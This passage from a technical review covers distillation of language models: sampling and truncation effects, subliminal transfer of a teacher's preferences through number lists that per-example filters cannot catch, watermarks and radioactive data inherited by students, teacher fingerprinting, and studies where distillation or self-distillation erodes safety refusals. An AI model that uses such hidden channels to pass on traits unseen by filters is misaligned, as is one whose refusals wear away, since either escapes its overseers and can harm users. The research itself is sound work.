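| The two highest probabilities | −0.06, −0.03, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| The most probable token | −0.40, 0.30, 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 |

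A student trained on tokens sampled at a temperature other than 1 learns the teacher's distribution at that temperature. It becomes less certain than the teacher at temperature 2 and more certain at temperatures below 1.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces the same text whether that token's probability is 0.6 or 0.99. Losing the information about how close the second most probable token was can make a student much less accurate, as it did with Asano and Saeed's ImageNet student.

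Many text generators use truncated sampling as a compromise. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest group whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both remove the unlikely tokens and scale up the probabilities of the rest, so the ratios between the remaining probabilities are preserved, but the student learns nothing about the removed tokens.

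Filtering has a similar effect on whole outputs. Let $F$ be the set of outputs that pass the filter, and $p(F)$ the teacher's total probability of producing one of them. The student then trains on

$$p(y\,|\,F) = \frac{p(y)}{p(F)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } F$$

Filtering out some of a teacher's outputs divides the probability of every remaining output by the same number, so the ratio between any two of them is unchanged. Suppose a teacher with a preference for cats mentions them in a fifth of its outputs, and the rest are lists of numbers in which 7 is slightly too common. A filter that deletes every output containing a word removes every mention of cats, but 7 remains exactly as common in the lists. To remove the excess 7s, the filter would have to select among the lists by their digits.

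### How much evidence one token gives

Sampled tokens match the teacher's probabilities on average, but a single token may reveal almost nothing about them. Suppose a trait raises the teacher's probability of some token from 0.30 to 0.31. Anyone who can read the teacher's probabilities sees the difference in a single query, but someone who sees only samples has to count how often the token appears across many of them.

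The usual measure of the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the samples are under one value than under the other. If the true probability is 0.31, one sample adds on average

$$0.31\,\ln\frac{0.31}{0.30} + 0.69\,\ln\frac{0.69}{0.70} \approx 0.00024$$

nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. This is the KL divergence between the two possibilities. For a small shift $\delta$ in a probability $p$, it is approximately

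$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

which gives $0.0001/0.42$, or 0.000238. Reaching an expected total of 3 nats then takes about 12,600 samples (the exact formula gives 12,700). A total of 3 nats means that the samples are about 20 times as probable under the true value. Luck still matters at that point, because in about one case in nine, 12,600 samples would favor the wrong value.

The evidence grows with the square of the shift, so a shift a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many samples, about 1.26 million. But evidence from different positions adds up, and training sets for language models are large. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers, with each digit a separate token. If the trait shifted the probability of every digit as in the example, the 300,000 digits would contain about 71 nats of evidence. If it affected only one digit in twenty, they would contain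 about 3.5 nats.

One list of 30 digits would contain at most 0.007 nats of evidence, which changes the odds that the model generating it has the trait by less than 1%. Any filter that judges each list separately therefore has almost no evidence to use, although the dataset as a whole may reveal the trait. Detectors for watermarked text similarly combine many small shifts.

These totals assume that one knows which tokens to count and in which direction each one shifts, information the student isn't given. Gradient descent adds up the slopes from all positions. The trait's contribution to that sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens only where the same weight change would explain many of the shifts, while the sampling noise grows with the square root of that number. In the example, the average slope due to the shift is 0.01 and the standard deviation from sampling is about 0.46, so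 the accumulated signal overtakes the noise after roughly 2,100 tokens if every token pushes the same weights in the same direction. If each context needed its own correction, more text about other contexts would not help.

### The highest probabilities or random samples

Anshumann and colleagues compared truncation with sampling for pretraining small language models. They ran a 3-billion-parameter teacher over web text and saved part of its distribution at each position to train 300-million-parameter students. Some students received the $k$ highest probabilities. Others received tokens drawn at random from the full distribution, with 50 draws per position in the main version. These draws produced only about 12 different tokens on average, because likely tokens were drawn repeatedly.

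With the highest probabilities, where $K$ is the set of tokens kept, the slope for each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \Big(\sum_{j \in K} p_j\Big) q_i - p_i$$

with $p_i$ set to zero for every token outside $K$. The slope for those tokens is always positive, so training keeps lowering their logits. It stops only when the student gives them no probability at all and has scaled up the rest, as in the example with three digits.

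The table shows the students' loss on text, where lower is better, and their calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| What the student received | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only, no teacher | 2.81 | 0.4–1.2 |
| 12 highest probabilities | 2.87 | 4.7 |
| 50 highest probabilities | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| 300 highest probabilities | 2.76 | 1.5 |
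| Random draws, 2.4 different tokens on average | 2.77 | 1.0 |
| Random draws, 12 different tokens on average | 2.75 | 0.8 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7 |

A student trained on twelve randomly drawn tokens did as well as one trained on the full distribution, while a student trained on the twelve most probable tokens did worse than one trained without a teacher. Gradients from the random draws pointed 4 degrees away from the full-distribution gradient and had the same length, whereas those from the most probable tokens pointed 58 degrees away and were 2.4 times as long.

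Part of the problem comes from the scaling rather than the missing tail. Anshumann and colleagues combined the missing tokens into one "ghost" token that held the leftover probability. With 50 tokens kept, this lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and almost eliminated the calibration error. Spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary also fixed the calibration, but it raised the loss to 2.85, since the tail of a language model's distribution is far from even.

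An unbiased estimate can also be too noisy to use. Anshumann and colleagues tried drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and weighting each by its probability. This weighting can make the estimate correct on average, but uniform draws nearly always miss the high-probability tokens, and training diverged.

Truncation still lets some information through, however. In a larger experiment, a student with 3 billion parameters learned from the 12 highest probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its loss was 2.50, worse than the 2.37 of a student trained without a teacher. Yet the teacher would have accepted 73.0% of the tokens it proposed, compared with 71.1% for the student without a teacher and 73.4% for one that learned from full distributions. The truncated student had learned the teacher's most likely tokens well, but had also learned to treat all others as impossible. A service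 that reveals only its top few probabilities would probably still pass on a trait that changes the order of likely tokens, but not one that affects only unlikely tokens.

This is good evidence that the average gradients are equal, but it doesn't quite test training on a teacher's text. The students were trained on web pages rather than the teacher's writing, and the main version used 50 draws for each position. Text has only one draw per position, so the variance is 50 times as large.

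### One translation per sentence

Distillation through text began with Kim and Rush, who wanted their student to match the teacher's distribution over whole translations. The number of possible translations grows exponentially with length, so they replaced the distribution with a single translation of each source sentence. They deliberately used beam search instead of sampling to find it. Beam search extends several promising partial translations at once and returns the one with the highest score. The student then trained on these translations in place of the human ones.

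A single translation seems a poor substitute for the whole distribution. On English to German, the translation the teacher produced by greedy decoding had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The table compares the teacher, with 221 million parameters, to students with 84 million. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity | Probability of its greedy translation |
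|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 | 0.9% |
| Student, word-level distillation | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| Student, teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 | 16.9% |

The student that learned from the teacher's translations became far more certain than its teacher, as the argument about greedy decoding predicts. Its perplexity almost tripled because it gave little probability to the human translations in the test. But its translations were much better, and with greedy decoding they beat the teacher's. Kim and Rush suggest that the small student no longer wasted parameters modeling every possible translation.

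Preserving the teacher's distribution and performing well on the task are therefore different goals. A developer who wants one good translation may prefer a biased training signal, and the student's benchmark scores will not measure how much of the teacher's distribution was lost.

### When the student writes the text

Training on a teacher's text has another limit, which better sampling cannot remove. The student learns what to do in contexts that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One early mistake can lead it into contexts that its training never covered. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, addressed this with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text itself. For a prompt $x$ and the student's sampled answer $y$, training reduces

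$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<j})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<j})\big)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The gradient treats the sampled answer as fixed. If the student goes wrong in the third line of a calculation, the teacher's probabilities show what should come next from there.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with the older T5 language models, using a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. They compared on-policy distillation with standard methods, which included training on the teacher's text and matching its full distributions on a fixed set of texts. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as the standard methods on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.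 On summarization, on-policy training with 5% of the articles and no human-written summaries beat full-distribution training on the whole dataset. So the choice of contexts can matter more than how much of each distribution the student receives.

On-policy distillation needs access to the teacher's probabilities and a student that can already write reasonable answers. Where developers have that access, the method has become an alternative to reinforcement learning. According to Lu and colleagues, it is appealing because the teacher gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers typically gives one score per attempt.

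This method also limits what a filter can find by reading the text. The student wrote all of it, so it reveals nothing directly about the teacher, which influences the student only through the numbers attached to each token. Through those numbers, the reference answers that Lu and colleagues showed only to the teacher could leave a trace in the student. By contrast, if the student receives only the teacher's text, everything it learns from the teacher must be present in tokens that an inspector can read, even if no inspector could recognize it.

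### Teacher temperature and the transfer of a preference

If a trait reached the student mainly through fine differences in probability, sampling at temperature 1 should pass it on and greedy decoding should suppress it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that this holds for some preferences and fails for others. (The claim in their title concerns a separate dispute over fine-tuning methods.)

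The teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continued lists of three-digit numbers under a system prompt that told it to love a certain animal. The student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, was fine-tuned on 10,000 outputs that contained only numbers and separators, then asked about its favorite animal. The preference for cats passed on best with greedy decoding, while the preference for eagles passed on better at higher temperatures.

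Nief and colleagues suggest an explanation based on divergent digits, the positions where the teacher with the prompt and the student without it predict different digits. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier found that transfer depended on such positions. If the teacher is confident in a divergent digit, greedy decoding writes that digit every time. If its probability is spread over several digits, greedy decoding still writes only the most likely one, and sampling at a higher temperature lets the others appear too. At a very high temperature, all digits become equally likely and the preference disappears from the text.

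A calculation with invented numbers shows that both patterns are possible. In the first case, the preference raises the probability of "4" from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers that of "6" from 0.55 to 0.45. In the second, the top digit stays at 0.98, while one rare digit rises from 0.005 to 0.015 and another falls from 0.015 to 0.005. The table gives the average evidence of the preference per token, in nats.

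| What the preference changes | Greedy | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of two likely digits | One token settles it | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| The order of two rare digits | 0 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

In the first case, a shift of 10 percentage points changes which digit greedy decoding produces, so the text exaggerates the teacher's preference. In the second case, greedy decoding removes all trace of the preference, while sampling at a temperature of 2 makes the rare digits common enough to notice without erasing the difference between them.

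Nief and colleagues only hypothesize that cats and eagles differ in this way, and one could test the idea by comparing the teacher's digit probabilities under the two prompts. Chance is also a concern, because they found that the strength of the transfer varied much more with the random seed used to generate the data than with the seed used in training. Two datasets from the same teacher at the same settings can therefore have quite different effects, as one would expect if the signal is weak and 10,000 lists are barely enough to distinguish it from sampling noise.

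## Watermarks and fingerprints that students inherit

A watermark's designer decides exactly which tokens become more likely, so researchers can measure how much of the signal reaches a student through sampled text. A trait such as a preference for cats is harder to measure this way, because it might shift the probabilities of a few digits but nobody knows in advance which ones. The watermark's tokens are chosen effectively at random, so the signal has no meaning for a reader to notice.

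### How a green-list watermark works

Developers watermark text so that they can later recognize it as machine-written. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a method that changes a model's logits while it writes and leaves its weights alone. In the version with a secret key, the generator does the following for each new token:

1. It feeds the previous token and the key into a hash function, which returns a number that looks random but is always the same for the same inputs.
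2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction $\gamma$ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. It adds a constant $\delta$ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples a token as usual.

If the green tokens had a total probability of $g$ before the change, their new total is

$$g' = \frac{g\,e^{\delta}}{1 - g + g\,e^{\delta}}$$

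Suppose a sentence begins "They walked to the", and the model gives "river" a probability of 0.4, "lake" 0.3, "sea" 0.2 and "pond" 0.1. After "the", the key puts only "lake" on the green list. With $\delta = 2$, the probability of "lake" rises to 0.76 and that of "river" falls to 0.14. The green list depends on the preceding word, so "lake" might be red after a different one.

The watermark has little effect when one token is much more likely than the rest. Suppose "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack" and is on the red list, and green tokens have half of the remaining 0.01. The model still writes "Obama" 96% of the time.

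To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens, $G$. In unmarked text of $T$ tokens, about $\gamma T$ should be green by chance. The z-score gives the excess in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, $\gamma$ was 0.25 and 28 of 36 tokens were green. Unmarked text would average 9 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so $z$ is 7.3. The p-value, the probability of an excess at least this large in unmarked text, is about $10^{-13}$ if the count follows a normal distribution. An exact calculation with 36 independent tokens gives $5 \times 10^{-11}$, about 350 times as large. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the z-score test produces false positives more often than its nominal rate.

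With a threshold of $z = 4$, the nominal false-positive rate is 0.003%. In a test with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, the detector missed 1.6% of watermarked 200-token texts. It mostly missed texts in which the model had few choices, such as passages the model had memorized. Rewriting a text can also weaken its watermark.

This signal is very strong for someone with the key. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, $\delta$ is 2 and all tokens are equally likely, 71% of the tokens will be green instead of 25%. Each token then gives about 0.47 nats of evidence, roughly 2,000 times as much as the shift from 0.30 to 0.31 in the earlier trait example. A watermark can therefore reach a student when a much fainter bias would not.

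### Marks in photographs

The first marks of this kind were in images. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, altered photographs so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace. They named the method after the radioactive tracers used in medicine.

"Radioactive data: tracing through training" describes a way to mark training photographs. The method starts with a trained network and picks a random direction $u_i$ for each class $i$ in the space of the network's features, the activations just before the classification layer. It then changes the pixels of each photograph imperceptibly, so that the photograph's features move in the direction for its class. The labels stay correct. A classifier trained on these photographs learns weights $w_i$ for each class that point slightly toward $u_i$.

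The test measures the cosine of the angle between $w_i$ and $u_i$. For a model that never saw the marked images, this cosine has mean 0 and variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.2 would be hard to explain by chance. Combining the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes makes smaller shifts detectable. A new network arranges its features differently, so the researchers first fitted a linear map between its features and those of the original network.

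The table gives the p-values for different shares of marked training images. Sablayrolles and colleagues made the marks with a ResNet-18, and the first three networks were trained from scratch on the images.

| Network tested | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | $10^{-6.9}$ | $10^{-12.3}$ | $10^{-50}$ | $10^{-131}$ |
| DenseNet-121 | $10^{-5.4}$ | $10^{-11.6}$ | $10^{-41}$ | $10^{-138}$ |
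| VGG-16 | $10^{-2.1}$ | $10^{-4.5}$ | $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-33}$ |
| Student of a marked ResNet-18 | $10^{-1.6}$ | $10^{-3.1}$ | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{-34}$ |

The mark therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It can also survive distillation from the full probabilities of a marked teacher (last row), although the evidence is weak when only 1% of the teacher's images were marked. Sablayrolles and colleagues don't specify the transfer set, so some of the student's trace may have come from marked images rather than the teacher's outputs.

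Detection was harder with neither the network's weights nor a distilled copy. A simpler test, which checked for a lower loss on marked images than on ordinary ones, worked only when at least 20% of the training data was marked. The method also assumes that whoever trains the model isn't looking for the mark.

### Language models trained on marked text

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in sampled text. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, generated 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark's green lists depended on the previous two tokens. They chose the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 as the student because its pretraining data differed from the teacher's, so a shared base model could not bias the results.

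The ordinary detector barely works on the student's text because the student doesn't learn the rule behind the watermark. The green list after "of the" is unrelated to the one after "in the", so the student has to learn which tokens to favor after each pair separately. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and 14 million tokens of text can contain at most 0.6% of them.

Sander and colleagues therefore tested the student on pairs it had probably seen. When they had access to the student's probabilities, they fed it watermarked text and checked whether its top prediction at each position was green. When they could only query the student, they prompted it with the teacher's instructions and scored the tokens that followed pairs from the teacher's watermarked text. The table shows what they could detect.

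| Access to the student | Teacher's owner kept the training text | Share of data marked | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Generated text only | Yes | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| Probabilities | No | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
| Generated text only | No | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

The last row covers the most realistic case, in which a company suspects a competitor but can only send questions to the competitor's chatbot. The test then takes roughly 10,000 queries.

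Careless counting can make this test useless, because a student may copy green tokens from a watermarked prompt and repeated phrases count the same evidence many times. Without a correction for copying, the text-only test gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$ for students that had never trained on watermarked text. With the correction, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

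Several conditions weaken the trace:

- **Longer windows.** With fully marked data and text-only access, the p-value was about $10^{-44}$ when the green list depended on one previous token, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four.
- **Lighter training.** Full fine-tuning gave $10^{-32}$, while a memory-saving form of LoRA gave $10^{-11}$.
- **More training on other text.** After a second round of fine-tuning on human writing, the p-value of one student rose from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.
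- **Testing in the wrong language.** A student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between $10^{-7.8}$ and $10^{-2.1}$ in four other languages.

The last result fits the explanation that the student learns a separate habit for each word pair, since texts in different languages share few pairs.

### Which watermarks a student can reproduce

A student may carry a trace that is detectable across hundreds of thousands of tokens but not in any single answer. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test, checking whether the ordinary detector could find the teacher's watermark in 200 tokens of text the student generated.

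They also used a watermark designed by Scott Aaronson. It hashes the previous $k$ tokens to give each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, then writes the token with the highest value of

$$r_i^{1/p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability for that token. The highest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$ belongs to the token with the lowest value of $-\ln r_i / p_i$. For a random key, $-\ln r_i$ follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 1, and dividing it by $p_i$ changes the rate to $p_i$. The smallest of several independent exponential variables is variable $i$ with a probability proportional to its rate, which here is simply $p_i$.

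Averaged over all possible keys, the method chooses each token as often as ordinary sampling would, so researchers call it distortion-free. But the teacher generates the student's training text with one fixed key, so the same few preceding words always favor the same next tokens, and the student can learn that pattern.

Gu and colleagues used Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher and generated 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each from it. One student started from the teacher's weights, and the other was Pythia, a separately pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. In another version, the Llama student learned from the teacher's full watermarked distributions instead of its text. The table shows the median p-value for 200 tokens. The green-list rows use $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\delta = 2$.

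| Watermark | Teacher | Llama student, full distributions | Llama student, text | Pythia student, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One green list for every position | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Green list, one previous token | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Green list, two previous tokens | $9 \times 10^{-18}$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
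| Aaronson, two previous tokens | $10^{-75}$ | $2 \times 10^{-12}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Aaronson, three previous tokens | $5 \times 10^{-73}$ | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Aaronson, four previous tokens | $4 \times 10^{-72}$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The Pythia student differed from the teacher in starting weights, size and tokenizer, but it still learned almost the same watermarks as the student that started from the teacher's weights. A statistical bias with no meaning can therefore pass from teacher to student through sampled tokens, even without a shared initialization.

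As the first row shows, a student easily learns a bias that is the same in every context, because every position in the training text supports the same correction. With longer windows, the watermark is just as detectable in the teacher's text, but the student has to learn many more separate corrections. More training helps the student learn them. When Gu and colleagues trained a student on full distributions for five times as long, its median p-value for the two-token green list fell from 0.1 to 0.012.

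Sander and colleagues detected a two-token watermark easily in 2024 because they pooled evidence from tens of thousands of tokens or more. Gu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the watermark from their student's writing, but Sander and colleagues, using a more sensitive test, still found traces after a second round of training.

A student that reproduces its teacher's watermark can also cause false accusations against the teacher, because the watermark does not prove that the teacher wrote the text. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on watermarked answers from Llama 2-Chat, with the refusals removed. Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers to none of the test questions, while Alpaca gave them to 71%, down from 80% before this training. Alpaca's harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 in the test for the watermark.

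### Marks designed to survive distillation

A watermark added during sampling disappears if someone obtains the model's weights and runs them with an ordinary sampler. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, therefore counts a watermark as a fingerprint of the model only if training has built it into the weights. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) describes how to do this with distillation. The owner trains the model to match a watermarked teacher, but only in a secret domain, such as text in French. The model's other text stays unmarked. The owner can later query a suspect model in the secret domain and look for the watermark.

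Protecting a model against unauthorized distillation is harder, because the owner doesn't control the student's training. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested three watermarks for this purpose: Aaronson's method, Google's SynthID, and their own, which switches randomly between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

A 14-billion-parameter teacher model generated solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept only complete, correct solutions without long repetitions, and dropped problems the student could already solve. This left between 1,991 and 2,408 solutions per method, which they used to train a 3-billion-parameter student with LoRA.

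All three watermarks were clearly detectable in the students. For TextSeal, the p-value was about $10^{-84}$, or $10^{-110}$ when the test gave more weight to positions where the next token was less predictable. Training also raised the students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, compared with 75.5% for a student trained on unwatermarked solutions. Filtering for quality did not remove the watermarks, since correct solutions contain them too.

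These p-values come from the easiest conditions for detection. The researchers had the student's weights and the exact solutions it trained on, and they scored more than a million tokens. The experiment doesn't show whether a company could detect the same trace by querying a competitor's model.

A watermark can also consist of invented facts. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, added passages about a fictitious entity to training data. A model that has memorized these facts can reveal them in its answers, so the data's owner can detect the watermark without the model's output probabilities. But a careful reader could find the invented facts by checking whether the text is true, which would not reveal a green-list bias.

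### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

Most teacher models don't watermark their text, but patterns in their writing can still identify them. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained each GPT-2 student on text from one of five larger models, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's output. The tasks were summarization, question answering and instruction following.

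The obvious ways to identify a student's teacher failed. A student's text was often no more similar to its teacher's than to another candidate's, and a classifier based on similarity had an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The true teacher also did not reliably assign a higher probability to its student's text than the other candidates did.

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with grammar. They replaced each word with its part of speech and listed the most common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. Classifiers based on words and short phrases were usually less accurate, though they were about as accurate on instruction-following.

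An error rate of 30% to 50% is far too high to support an accusation. The method also works only if the real teacher is among the five candidates, because it would pick one of them even if the student had learned from a sixth. Models trained on similar data may share habits, and further fine-tuning may change those habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) pools evidence across prompts by choosing the candidate with the highest average score, in tests on 24 students of three teachers. Pooling can reduce random errors, but the choice is still limited to the listed candidates. A watermark test doesn't need a list of candidates, and because the key is random, the watermark's owner can calculate how often the test would wrongly flag a model.

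## What language models inherit from their teachers

Students copy a teacher's style, including the grammatical habits that can identify the teacher, more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. Crowd workers who did not know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

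The table shows how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same question, so its score is roughly the best a student could get.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
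| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The students' factual accuracy did not improve. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. When Gudibande and colleagues asked how two reinforcement learning methods differ, their best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

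Style probably transfers easily because it is present in every answer, so all the training examples push the student in the same direction, as they did with the watermark that used one green list for every position. A fact, by contrast, may appear in only one example, and learning it doesn't help the student learn other facts.

The same student did better with narrower training, scoring 27 after fine-tuning on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT. So few examples can't have contained most of the answers in the test. Gudibande and colleagues think fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract what it already learned in pretraining. The scoring also required an exact match, so the student with broader training may have lost some points because its answers were chatty rather than wrong.

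### Learning from a teacher's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers now train students on those steps, so the training text contains a method as well as a conclusion. In the TextSeal watermark experiment, training on about 2,000 correct solutions raised a student's accuracy on school mathematics by more than 10 percentage points. Gudibande and colleagues' contrast between style and ability therefore holds better for facts than for methods. A student with good pretraining can learn a way of working from a few thousand examples, but it can't learn a fact that is missing from both its pretraining and the teacher's text.

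Students can also pick up the way their teacher's reasoning leads to a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On some harmful prompts, the first sentence of the Llama model's reasoning determined whether it refused, and opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. A Qwen model distilled from the same teacher had the same weakness, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The two students started from different pretrained models, so the teacher's text is the likely source of the weakness. A firmer test would train the same two pretrained models on another teacher's reasoning.

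### Refusals and harmful answers

Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their students' outputs became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the students learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. This suggested that students pick up safety as part of a teacher's style. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Compared with the models they started from, six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave somewhat fewer harmful responses, but their accuracy at identifying risky content was 2.17% lower.

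A student can become less safe than both its teacher and its own starting model. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on answers from Meditron-7B, a medical model, without any examples intended to teach safety. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave 43 unsafe answers, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for Llama 3 before this training. Copying the teacher can't explain all of the student's unsafe behavior, because the student gave more unsafe answers than the teacher did.

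Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without a teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled them from larger models of the same families, using a dataset of harmless instructions. To measure the effect of fine-tuning separately, they also fine-tuned the same small models on the dataset's reference answers, with no teacher. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in two tests. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's.

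| Student and test | Before training | No teacher, chat template | Distilled, chat template | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |
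| Qwen 2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |

The middle column shows that Gemma became just as unsafe on SORRY-Bench without a teacher, so the large increase in the fourth row need not come from the teacher. The same is true of Qwen on both tests. Distillation clearly made things worse only for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench.

Training on plain text did less damage, perhaps because all the tests used the chat template. The largest increases occurred when both teacher and student used the chat template. When the student used it and the teacher did not, Llama's rate on HarmBench was only 13.4% and Gemma's on SORRY-Bench 18.3%. These results don't fully support Budathoki and colleagues' conclusion that the student's template matters most.

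A model can even lose its safety training by distilling itself. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models that repeatedly learned from their own outputs on harmless data came to comply with many more harmful requests, while still following ordinary instructions as well as before. The teacher changed along with the student. When the teacher was instead frozen at its original weights, the model kept learning from the same 20 safe answers and did not become more compliant with harmful requests.

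### When the training text consists of refusals

The obvious remedy, including the teacher's refusals in the student's training data, can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected OpenAI o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on those responses with LoRA. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

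The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. Among the students, Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 5.0% before training to an average of 19.7% over several training runs, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. Llama 3 8B's rate did not change significantly from 12.5%. All three students' scores in school mathematics also fell by 5 to 8 percentage points.

Much of the problem was visible in the text of o1-mini's responses. Another model classified 57% of them as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" responses, which discuss a sensitive subject without quite being harmful. A small student may learn from the boundary responses to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop. Removing them reduced or reversed the loss of safety. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students amplified o1-mini's own weaknesses, but there is little evidence for this because the study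 had no students of another teacher for comparison.

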